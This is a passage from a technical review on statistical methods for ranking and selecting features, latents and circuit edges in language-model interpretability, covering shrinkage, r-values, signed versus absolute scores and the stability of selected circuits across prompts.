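Here $\mu$ is the true effect in standard errors and $p(z)$ is the density of the observed z-scores. If every true effect is zero, $p(z)$ is a standard normal density, the slope of its logarithm is $-z$, and the estimate is zero for every feature. If true effects and errors have equal spread, the slope is $-z/2$ and each estimate is half the observed z-score, as in the formula for the normal prior.

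To estimate the slope, a researcher counts the z-scores in bins of equal width and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes this use of the formula in genetics, where the units are single-letter differences in DNA. In feature selection, the bins at the two ends would contain few features, so the slope would be least certain for the features that make the list.

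Both methods rely on features being comparable. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a later version of the work from Meta, points out that shrinkage with a single prior treats all units as exchangeable, meaning there is no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a larger effect from one than from another. Mudd and colleagues add a separate amount of shrinkage for each experiment to make the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

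Standard shrinkage also assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this assumption clearly false in data on American neighborhoods. The task was to pick the neighborhoods where children from poor families did best as adults. Neighborhoods with few poor families had noisier estimates, and children from those families also tended to do better. Standard shrinkage pulled these estimates towards an overall average that was too low for them. For a few measures of success, it picked worse neighborhoods than the unshrunk estimates did.

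Chen's remedy lets the mean and spread of the prior vary with the standard error. Chen tested it in an exercise modelled on an earlier study that used standard shrinkage to select neighborhoods in Seattle. Across the measures of success, the remedy's median gain over standard shrinkage was 3.2 times standard shrinkage's gain over the raw estimates.

For SAE latents, the relation may go the other way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that seldom reappeared with a new seed fired less often and mattered less to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Estimating separate priors for rare and common latents would allow for this. In the example with 1,020 latents, the rare latents' scores vary about as much as their standard errors predict, so their estimated $\omega$ would be close to zero and their scores would shrink almost to zero.

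### The r-value

Sorting features by their shrunken scores doesn't necessarily give the best list, even though each score is a good estimate of its feature's effect. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, aim to maximise the expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one. For a list of fixed length, the expected overlap is the sum of the listed features' probabilities of belonging to the true top list, so the best list contains the features with the highest probabilities.

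The table below compares three latents under a normal prior with a spread of 0.02. Under this prior, the top 1% of latents have true effects above 0.047, and the top 5% have true effects above 0.033.

| Latent | Score | Standard error | z-score | Shrunken score | Chance of being in true top 1% | Chance of being in true top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, weak | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.0099 | 0% | 0% |
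| Common, strong | 0.042 | 0.002 | 21 | 0.0416 | under 1% | nearly 100% |
| Rare | 0.080 | 0.020 | 4 | 0.0400 | 32% | 69% |

The best order depends on the length of the list. The strong common latent has a slightly higher shrunken score than the rare one, but its effect is almost certainly below 0.047, so it has almost no chance of belonging to the true top 1%. The rare latent has a chance of about one in three. For a list of the top 5%, the strong common latent is the better choice.

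The r-value combines these orders into a single ranking. In outline, the calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate the prior from the scores of all the features.
2. Choose a range of list lengths $\alpha$, as fractions of all the features, with more values near zero.
3. For each $\alpha$, find the effect $\theta_\alpha$ that only a fraction $\alpha$ of true effects exceed, and calculate every feature's probability $V_\alpha$ of having an effect of at least $\theta_\alpha$.
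4. For each $\alpha$, find the cutoff $\lambda_\alpha$ that a fraction $\alpha$ of these probabilities reach.
5. Give each feature the smallest $\alpha$ at which its $V_\alpha$ reaches $\lambda_\alpha$. This is its r-value.

A feature with an r-value of 0.01 is first included when the list contains the top 1% of features. Sorting by r-value from smallest to largest gives the top of the list, and repeating the calculation with the signs of the scores reversed gives the bottom.

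Henderson and Newton illustrate the method with the free throws of 461 basketball players in the 2013–14 NBA season. Thirteen players never missed, but their median number of attempts was 4, compared with 82 for the whole league.

| Player | Made / attempted | Rank by percentage | Rank by shrunken percentage | Rank by r-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Roberts | 125 / 133 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Ray Allen | 105 / 116 | 25 | 8 | 7 |
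| Mike Muscala | 14 / 14 | 7 (tied) | 34 | 8 |
| Kevin Durant | 703 / 805 | 45 | 13 | 22 |

Ranking by raw percentage favors players with few attempts, while ranking by shrunken percentage favors players with many, such as Durant. Ranking by r-value falls between the two. ESPN ranked only players who had made at least 125 free throws, which excluded Allen. Requiring a minimum number of active prompts for each SAE latent can likewise exclude rare latents whose effects are large enough to be convincing.

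In a test partway through the season, when Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts, the r-value ranked him 2nd and the shrunken percentage ranked him 12th. He finished with the highest percentage among the players who met ESPN's minimum. This is one favorable case, but in simulations based on the full season, the r-value also identified the best shooters more accurately than either alternative.

The guarantee of maximum overlap holds only if the model of effects and errors is right. In Henderson and Newton's simulations, the r-value lost accuracy when they assumed a normal prior but the true effects had much heavier tails. The effects of SAE latents are probably heavy-tailed too, with most near zero and a few large, so a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide distribution should fit them better. Henderson and Newton also expect the r-value to help most when many units have real effects and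 the standard errors differ a lot. When the standard errors are similar, all four rules give nearly the same list, and a researcher can sort by the average score.

### Measuring the selected features again

None of these rules makes the original scores of the selected features safe to report. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) cites recent methods for calculating valid confidence intervals for the group with the highest average. For ablation scores, a simpler solution is to measure the selected features again on prompts that weren't used to select them. The errors on the new prompts are independent of those on the old ones, so they are as likely to be negative as positive, and the usual average and standard error are valid again.

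In the example with 1,020 latents, the 20 with the highest average scores had a mean score of 0.048, but none had a real effect. If each of those 20 latents fires on four new prompts, their new scores will average about zero, with a standard error of 0.0045 if the errors are independent. This is enough to show that the list as a whole was mostly noise. Each individual score still has a standard error of 0.02, so testing whether a particular latent has a small effect requires more prompts on which it fires. Researchers can find these prompts by recording the latent's activation on a large collection of text, which requires no ablations.

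Splitting an existing set of prompts leaves fewer for selection. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and kept 1,755 for measuring effects. When new prompts are easy to get, a researcher can use all the old ones for selection and measure effects on the new ones. Ablating 40 selected latents on 400 new prompts takes 16,000 runs, compared with about 6.6 million for all 16,384 latents. These runs should be exact ablations, because a second round of gradient attribution would repeat much of the first round's bias.

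The winner's curse returns if the researcher picks the best of the remeasured latents and reports its new score. Among 20 latents with no effect and a standard error of 0.02, the highest new score will be about 0.037 on average. Reporting all 20 new scores avoids this bias, as does measuring the chosen latent again on a third set of prompts. The researcher needs a formal test of the ranking to decide whether the order within the list is reliable.

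Testing on new prompts also can't determine whether the selected latents depend on the particular SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that, in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match in an SAE trained with a different random seed. Steering with a selected latent separately tests whether it influences what the model writes.

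## Signed, absolute and separate lists for the two ends

"The most important features" can mean the features with the most positive scores, the most negative scores or the largest scores regardless of sign. The most positive features are the ones to study or remove to find out what produces a behaviour. The most negative ones can help explain why a model misses an answer it could have given. A list sorted by absolute score mixes both kinds and suits a search for everything that affects the output. Using ranks doesn't settle this choice, because a researcher can rank either signed or absolute scores.

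### Effects that cancel

A feature with large effects can be missing from both ends of a signed list. The scores in this example are in percentage points.

| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −20 | 0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| D | −5 | −7 | −6 | 3.5 | 6 |

B is the top feature and D the bottom one by both mean score and mean rank. A has the largest effect on each prompt, but its effects cancel out, and its ranks of 1 and 4 average to the middle. A might promote whichever name comes first in a sentence, which helps when that name is the answer and hurts when it isn't.

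Sorting by the absolute value of the mean doesn't help A, whose mean is zero. The absolute value has to go inside the average, where it always gives at least as large a score:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|s_{ij}\right|.$$

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution by the left side but use the right side for gradient attribution, so that effects of opposite sign are less likely to hide an important component. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) avoids cancellation between prompts by building a separate circuit for each prompt from the connections with the highest absolute scores.

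Noise doesn't average out when the scores being averaged are absolute values. Suppose a feature has no effect, and its score on each prompt has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean absolute score will be about 0.04, whether there are 10 prompts or 10,000. A feature that reliably raises the probability by 0.03 would rank below it. Mean absolute scores therefore work best with exact teacher-forced ablations, where the variation between prompts is real. If a feature has a high mean absolute score but a mean signed score near zero, it is worth averaging its scores separately for different kinds of prompt.

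Effects can also cancel within a prompt, because gradient attribution sums a feature's estimated effects over all tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this for edges (connections between two components). Adding signed scores over five token positions kept 87 to 93% of the total absolute attribution, so 7 to 13% cancelled. The overall loss is small, but individual edges may lose much more.

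Gradient attribution can miss components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. To find them, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Two of the most serious omissions this corrected were components with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The method needs one backward pass per layer, and its scores have no sign, so a researcher needs exact ablations to learn which end of the list a component belongs to.

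Absolute values can create a different problem when researchers score groups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the low-level edges that represent the same connection and scores each group by the sum of their absolute attributions. This prevents positive and negative attributions from canceling, but larger groups accumulate more noise. A hundred edges with no effect and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 would total about 0.08, more than a single edge with a real effect of 0.05.

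### Two measures for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses signed scores for one of its measures and absolute scores for the other. Both measures test circuits of many sizes. For each size, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked edges and replaces the activations on all the others with those from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different correct answer. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ of the full model $N$ is

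$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of all edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD) are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

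The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR, where higher is better, because suppressing edges reduce a circuit's performance. For CMD, where lower is better, it ranks them by absolute score, because suppressing edges are part of how the full model works.

The example below has four features with additive effects of 5, 3, 2 and −4, so the full model's total is 6. The middle columns show the faithfulness of circuits with one to four features, and the last two show simple averages used in place of CPR and CMD.

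| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: 5, 3, 2, −4 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Absolute: 5, −4, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mixed: 5, 3, −4, 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The signed order performs best because it adds the suppressing feature last. Although CMD uses the absolute order, that order has the worst distance because it adds the suppressing feature before most of the features that offset it.

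*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly identifies strong suppressing components puts them in its small circuits and so scores worse on CMD. Its own method adjusts the backward pass for components that compensate for each other. It averaged a CPR of 2.13 across 11 model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, a standard method that averages gradients over several points between a prompt and its counterfactual. The two methods performed about equally on CMD. The paper suggests that the new method may be better at telling positive effects from negative ones, which CMD does not measure. The example supports the objection to the ranking rule, but the distance itself is still a reasonable measure, since the mixed order does well on it.

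### Edges that change sign

A signed list is only useful if the signs are right. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry to a competition based on the benchmark, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of the data. Excluding edges with an average score of almost exactly zero, the score's sign changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions.

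A constant sign across 10 samples is only modest evidence. If they are bootstrap samples, an edge whose average score is one standard error from zero has an 82% chance of changing sign at least once. The chance falls to 21% at two standard errors and 1% at three.

To remove unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues drew $\tau = 10$ bootstrap samples and calculated the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of each edge's 10 scores. They kept an edge only if the interval

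$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

was entirely on one side of a fixed threshold. This interval is too narrow. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized sample, so $\sigma_e$ by itself estimates the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ gives the simulation error, which is how far the mean of 10 bootstrap scores is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many. Running more bootstraps reduces the simulation error but adds no information about new prompts.

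An edge with a score of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.010 has a correct interval of about −0.010 to 0.030, so its sign is uncertain. The formula above gives 0.004 to 0.016 with 10 bootstraps and 0.0094 to 0.0106 with 1,000. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no effect passes the filter more than half the time with 10 bootstraps and about 85% of the time with 100, although the intended rate is 5%. The remedy is to use $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$ with many more bootstraps, or the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores.

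Using more bootstraps therefore makes the filter less strict. To pass, an edge's score must be at least about 0.88 standard errors from zero with 5 bootstraps, 0.62 with 10 and 0.51 with 15. Nikankin and colleagues tried all three settings, and none was best in every case. The filter may still improve circuits, but passing it isn't evidence at the 95% level that an edge's sign is right.

Their second idea, the positive–negative ratio, mixes signed and absolute selection. For a circuit of $k$ edges and a ratio of 0.6, one takes the $0.6k$ edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the remaining places by absolute score. In the four-feature example, this rule (with $0.6k$ rounded up) produces the mixed order, which had the smallest distance.

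The table below shows the results on the validation prompts. The filter columns use 10 bootstraps, and the science questions come from a school-level test.

| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter | CMD, ratio | CMD, filter and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 | 0.157 |
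| Gemma-2, names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The filter raised CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four, including an elevenfold increase for Qwen-2.5 on names. This is probably because large circuits dominate CMD, since half of the integral covers circuits with more than half of the edges. A filter that discards a third of the edges limits every circuit to the remaining two thirds, and the weak edges may matter a lot together. The ratio improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three, even though Nikankin and colleagues chose its value separately for each case on these same prompts.

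The gains were less consistent on the public test set. There, Nikankin and colleagues also built circuits with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score, instead of the usual edge-by-edge method. With the ratio, this improved CMD in four of six cases, by less than 0.003, and worsened it in two, by up to 0.010. With the filter, it improved CPR in four cases and lowered it in two. The programming method found sets with much higher total scores, but the circuits were barely more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' real importance.

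On the private test set, the combination of filter, ratio and integer programming did much worse than EAP-IG in one case. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that its CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. In the other eight cases, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The organisers found no clear winner among the entries and concluded that the best method seems to depend on the measure.

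### Ranking absolute scores and recovering the sign

Another entry to the competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), began with EAP-IG scores and refined them by edge pruning, which trains a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every edge. To set the mask's starting values, it ranked the edges within each layer by absolute score, rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and converted them into probabilities of keeping each edge.

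Suppose one layer has edges that score 0.30, −0.02 and 0.01, and another has edges that score 0.003, −0.002 and 0.001. Both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0. The strongest edge in the weak layer starts with the same value as an edge a hundred times stronger, and the suppressing edges look like supporting ones. Training can correct the first problem by changing the mask, but it can't restore the signs because the mask has no negative values.

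Mondorf and colleagues tried two ways to recover the signs. One reuses the signs of the original EAP-IG scores, including any that were unstable. The other runs the model with the trained mask and takes the sign of the gradient of some output measure with respect to each mask value. The meaning of this second sign depends on the measure. If the measure is the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's, the sign shows whether keeping an edge brings the two outputs closer, which a suppressing edge can also do. When they searched for the best settings on validation prompts, the gradient signs worked better for GPT-2 on names, and the original signs worked better for Qwen-2.5 on both names and multiple choice.

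On the private test set, the refined scores raised CPR for GPT-2 from 1.89 to 2.37 but left it almost unchanged for Qwen-2.5 on both tasks. Average CMD rose slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04. Averaging the refined scores with those of three gradient methods gave the best CPR overall, 1.83, with a CMD of 0.03. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test a version that started from magnitudes, so we can't tell from these results whether ranking helped.

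### Insertion and deletion

Researchers can also test the two ends of a single ranking separately. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, do this for decision trees, where the features are input variables. Let $f(S)$ be the prediction when the model knows only the features in $S$. If $S_k^+$ contains the top $k$ of $N$ features and $S_k^-$ the bottom $k$, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(S_k^+), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(S_k^-).$$

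A high insertion score means that the top features raise the prediction by themselves. The deletion score is named for deleting the top features, which is the same as keeping only the bottom ones, and a low score means that the prediction stays low with only those features.

Insertion and deletion can disagree only when features interact. If their effects are additive, the effects of the top $k$ features and the remaining $N-k$ have the same total in every order, so an order that raises insertion must lower deletion by the same amount. For an example of interaction, suppose the output is 1 if A or B is present, plus 0.6 if C is present.

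| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| C, A, B | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| A, B, C | 1.20 | 1.27 |

The best order for insertion puts A first and B last, because B adds nothing once A is present. For deletion, C should come first. Ordinary ablation, which ablates one feature at a time, scores C at 0.6 and both A and B at zero, so it gives the best order for deletion but not for insertion.

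Li and colleagues found such disagreements when they compared several versions of the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature to many sets, on nine datasets. The version with the best insertion score often didn't have the best deletion score. Their own method searches for a set of features that makes the prediction as high as possible while the remaining features make it as low as possible. It clearly beat the alternatives on insertion but was only competitive on deletion. For ablation scores, a researcher can supplement the top-$k$ drop with the same test on the bottom $k$ features, whose removal should raise the output.

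### Different lengths and error rates for each end

Scores at the bottom of a signed list rarely mirror those at the top. When the model already gives its answer a probability near 1, ablating a suppressing feature can raise that probability only slightly, so suppressing features score close to zero. Their scores may also vary less. Suppose a supporting feature scores 0.012 with a standard error of 0.010, while a suppressing one scores −0.012 with a standard error of 0.002. Sorting by absolute score ranks them equally, although the first is only 1.2 standard errors from zero and the second is 6. The standard errors can differ on the log-odds scale too.

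The choice of intervention can also put a feature at the wrong end of the ranking. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on the name task by adding random noise to the model's representation of a repeated name, then restoring one attention head at a time. One head in the first layer appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so restoring its activation didn't show what it normally contributes. When they replaced the name with a different one, the head no longer appeared harmful.

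The two ends may also differ in how many real effects they have. Suppose again that almost all of 16,384 latents have no effect, so chance puts about 22 of them beyond 3 standard errors at each end. If 122 latents are above the upper cutoff and 30 are below the lower one, about 18% of the top list is noise, compared with 73% of the bottom list. A single list by absolute score would have 152 entries, about 29% of them noise, and that average would hide how unreliable the suppressing features are.

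With separate lists, the researcher can move the lower cutoff without changing the upper one. At −4 standard errors, chance produces about 0.5 entries, so if three latents remain, about 17% of the bottom list is noise. The two lists then have similar error rates but very different lengths, with 122 entries in the top list and 3 in the bottom. Taking the same number from each end would either leave out most of the supporting features or fill the bottom list with noise.

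The acceptable error rate can also differ between the two lists. A researcher looking for features that suppress a dangerous behaviour may prefer a longer bottom list with more false entries, because missing a real one could have serious consequences and exact ablations can rule out the false ones. If the aim is to disable the top features in a deployed model, there is reason to keep that list short, because disabling a false entry could damage unrelated abilities.

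## How stable selected features are in published studies

No published study appears to have compared mean ranks with mean magnitudes on the same ablation scores. Several studies measure how much a list of features chosen by magnitude changes with the prompts, the scoring method or the way of combining scores. Others compare rank-based and magnitude-based selection on activations, or test the selected features by ablation and steering.

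### The same model with different prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on single prompts by replacing the edge's activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt and recording the change in the output. The tasks were choosing the right name and completing a year to make it later than another year in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For gradient estimates of the same effects, it was often larger than the mean.

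An average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. That is precise enough to separate a strong edge from one with no effect, but not to order edges of similar strength reliably. If two edges' true effects differ by 5% and their errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks higher in about 24% of samples when the standard error is 5%, and in about 36% when it is 10%. A list of fixed length usually has near ties like this at its cutoff.

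Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, found a circuit from each with EAP-IG and compared every pair of circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges.

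| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
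| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The paraphrase experiment left out subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations that all three experiments cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets that standard.

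The low bootstrap figures are puzzling because, in theory, averages from two bootstrap samples differ by about as much as averages from two new datasets of the same size, so the circuits should overlap about equally. Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual edges. But the experiments may also have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. On the name task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and 15% in the experiment with new datasets, a difference that resampling alone would hardly cause.

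A few borderline edges can also lower the index a lot when circuits are small. Across various settings, the name circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges. If two circuits of seven edges share six of them, their index is 6/8, or 0.75.

Another experiment suggests that the uncertainty is mostly about edges of moderate importance. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, varying the prompts, the scoring method and other settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of those, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and four in more than 80%. Selection by magnitude reliably excluded almost all the edges, but most of the remaining ones appeared in some circuits and not in others.

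### Conductance

A better scoring method can make the lists more stable without any change to the selection rule. Wu, Tonin and Cevher, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose replacing the integrated gradients of EAP-IG with conductance. Both methods move the input from the counterfactual prompt to the original one in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. The two scores are

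$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right).$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in the activation by its average gradient. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step.

The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose activation A rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. Conductance gives A's real contribution, 0.9, but integrated gradients give 0.5. If activation B rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 0.7, both methods correctly give 0.7. Integrated gradients therefore rank B above A, although A contributes more. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always orders the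 branches by the size of their exact effects, while integrated gradients can get the order wrong.

To compare stability, they took about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement. They found a circuit from each subsample by keeping the edges with the largest absolute average scores, then computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Conductance circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, and were about as faithful to the full model. Since both methods used averaged magnitudes, the improvement came from less noisy scores. Ranking the EAP-IG scores within each prompt would not have had the same effect, because it would have kept B ahead of A.

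Stable lists aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that repeats the same errors on every subsample would also have a high index. Zhang and Wang tested accuracy by comparing the order of attention heads under gradient attribution with their order under exact patching. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, so 68% to 86% of pairs were in the same order under both methods.

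The top of the list can be much more accurate than the full order. On the name task in GPT-2 small, gradient attribution found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. It missed the 7th-largest, which it ranked 27th. The second-order correction moved that head up to 12th and found all 20. But GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, while an SAE has thousands of latents that could displace the right ones.

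### Different templates, different circuits

Some of the variation between prompts is systematic rather than noise. Wu and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small separately on 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts built from several templates, and ranked all the edges for each prompt by absolute score. When they mapped the prompts so that those with similar rankings lay close together, the prompts clustered by template.

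Wu and colleagues also selected a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Maps for Pythia-160M and for the name and year tasks showed the same dependence on templates. Each ranking describes how the model processes a single prompt, and Wu and colleagues didn't average the rankings to select edges. The result still affects the choice between ranks and magnitudes, because averaging treats prompts that use different mechanisms as repeated measurements of the same one.

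Suppose half of all prompts come from template 1 and half from template 2. Edge A has an effect of 10 points on template 1 and none on template 2, while edge C has an effect of 4 points on both. A's average over all prompts is 5, so it should rank above C. But the number of template 1 prompts varies between random samples of 20, so A's average falls below C's in 13% of samples and ties with it in another 12%, even though every score is exact.

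Using ranks would make this selection more stable. If C ranks 30th on every prompt, its mean rank is always 30. If A ranks first on template 1 and near the middle of 32,491 edges on template 2, its mean rank is about 8,000. C would therefore place above A in almost every sample. But the stable list would leave out A, which has the largest effect on half the prompts, so a higher Jaccard index wouldn't mean that the better edge had been selected.

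In this example, taking 10 prompts from each template solves the problem because A's average is then always 5. But only a separate average for each template would show that A has no effect on template 2.

These results are compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits from paraphrased datasets. Those circuits came from scores averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar averages even if their prompts use different circuits, so high overlap between datasets doesn't show that the selected edges work together on any one prompt. Wu and colleagues also argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because there is no limit to the number of templates.

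### Sum or median

Méloux and colleagues came closest to testing magnitudes against a more robust statistic when they kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found a circuit of 28 edges when they summed the scores and replaced activations with their averages. They found only 10 edges when they took the median score and used activations from the counterfactual prompts as replacements. The two circuits shared three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for some of the low overlap, since the index would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all 10 edges of the smaller one.

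The published figures also let us separate the effects of the two changes. With sums and counterfactual activations, the circuit had 16 edges and an index of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit. This is 16/28, so all 16 edges were among the 28, and changing the replacement activations removed 12 edges and added none. The median circuit shared only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge circuit. Most of the disagreement therefore came from switching from sum to median. The same calculation works for the other two tasks.

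| Task | Edges with the sum | Edges with the median | Edges in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 16 | 10 | at most 3 |
| Names | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 |

Summing the scores puts features in the same order as taking their mean, while the median, like a rank, ignores how extreme the largest scores are. Choosing the median over the mean changed most of the list on two tasks and hardly changed it on the third. The result comes from only one model, and the median isn't the same as a mean of per-prompt ranks, but it shows that the choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of prompts.

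On each task, the two circuits differed from the full model's answers equally often (on 20% of prompts for years, 69% for names and 75% for agreement), so the comparison doesn't show which statistic is better. The two year circuits reproduce the model's answers fairly well even though their edges are largely different, while the name and agreement circuits mostly fail to reproduce them. Méloux and colleagues didn't measure how stable the median circuits are when the prompts change. They suggest robust statistics and shrinkage to make selection more stable, but leave both to future work.

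*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares two ways of ranking edges. The first sums absolute scores over all token positions and examples. The second adds the signed scores across positions within each example before taking absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. Both rankings use magnitudes, so the comparison does not test whether per-prompt ranks would do better.

### Ranks and means of activations

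Guo and colleagues compared ranks with means more directly, though they used activations rather than ablation scores. For each task, they sorted the prompts by the log-probability the model gave the right answer and took the top and bottom thirds. One rule selected the SAE latents whose mean activations differed most between the two groups, and another applied the Mann–Whitney test mentioned earlier to the same groups. The table below breaks down the earlier comparison of held-out ablation effects by model and adds the difference-in-means rule. The figures are absolute changes in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

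| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | All 28 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Rank test on activations | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
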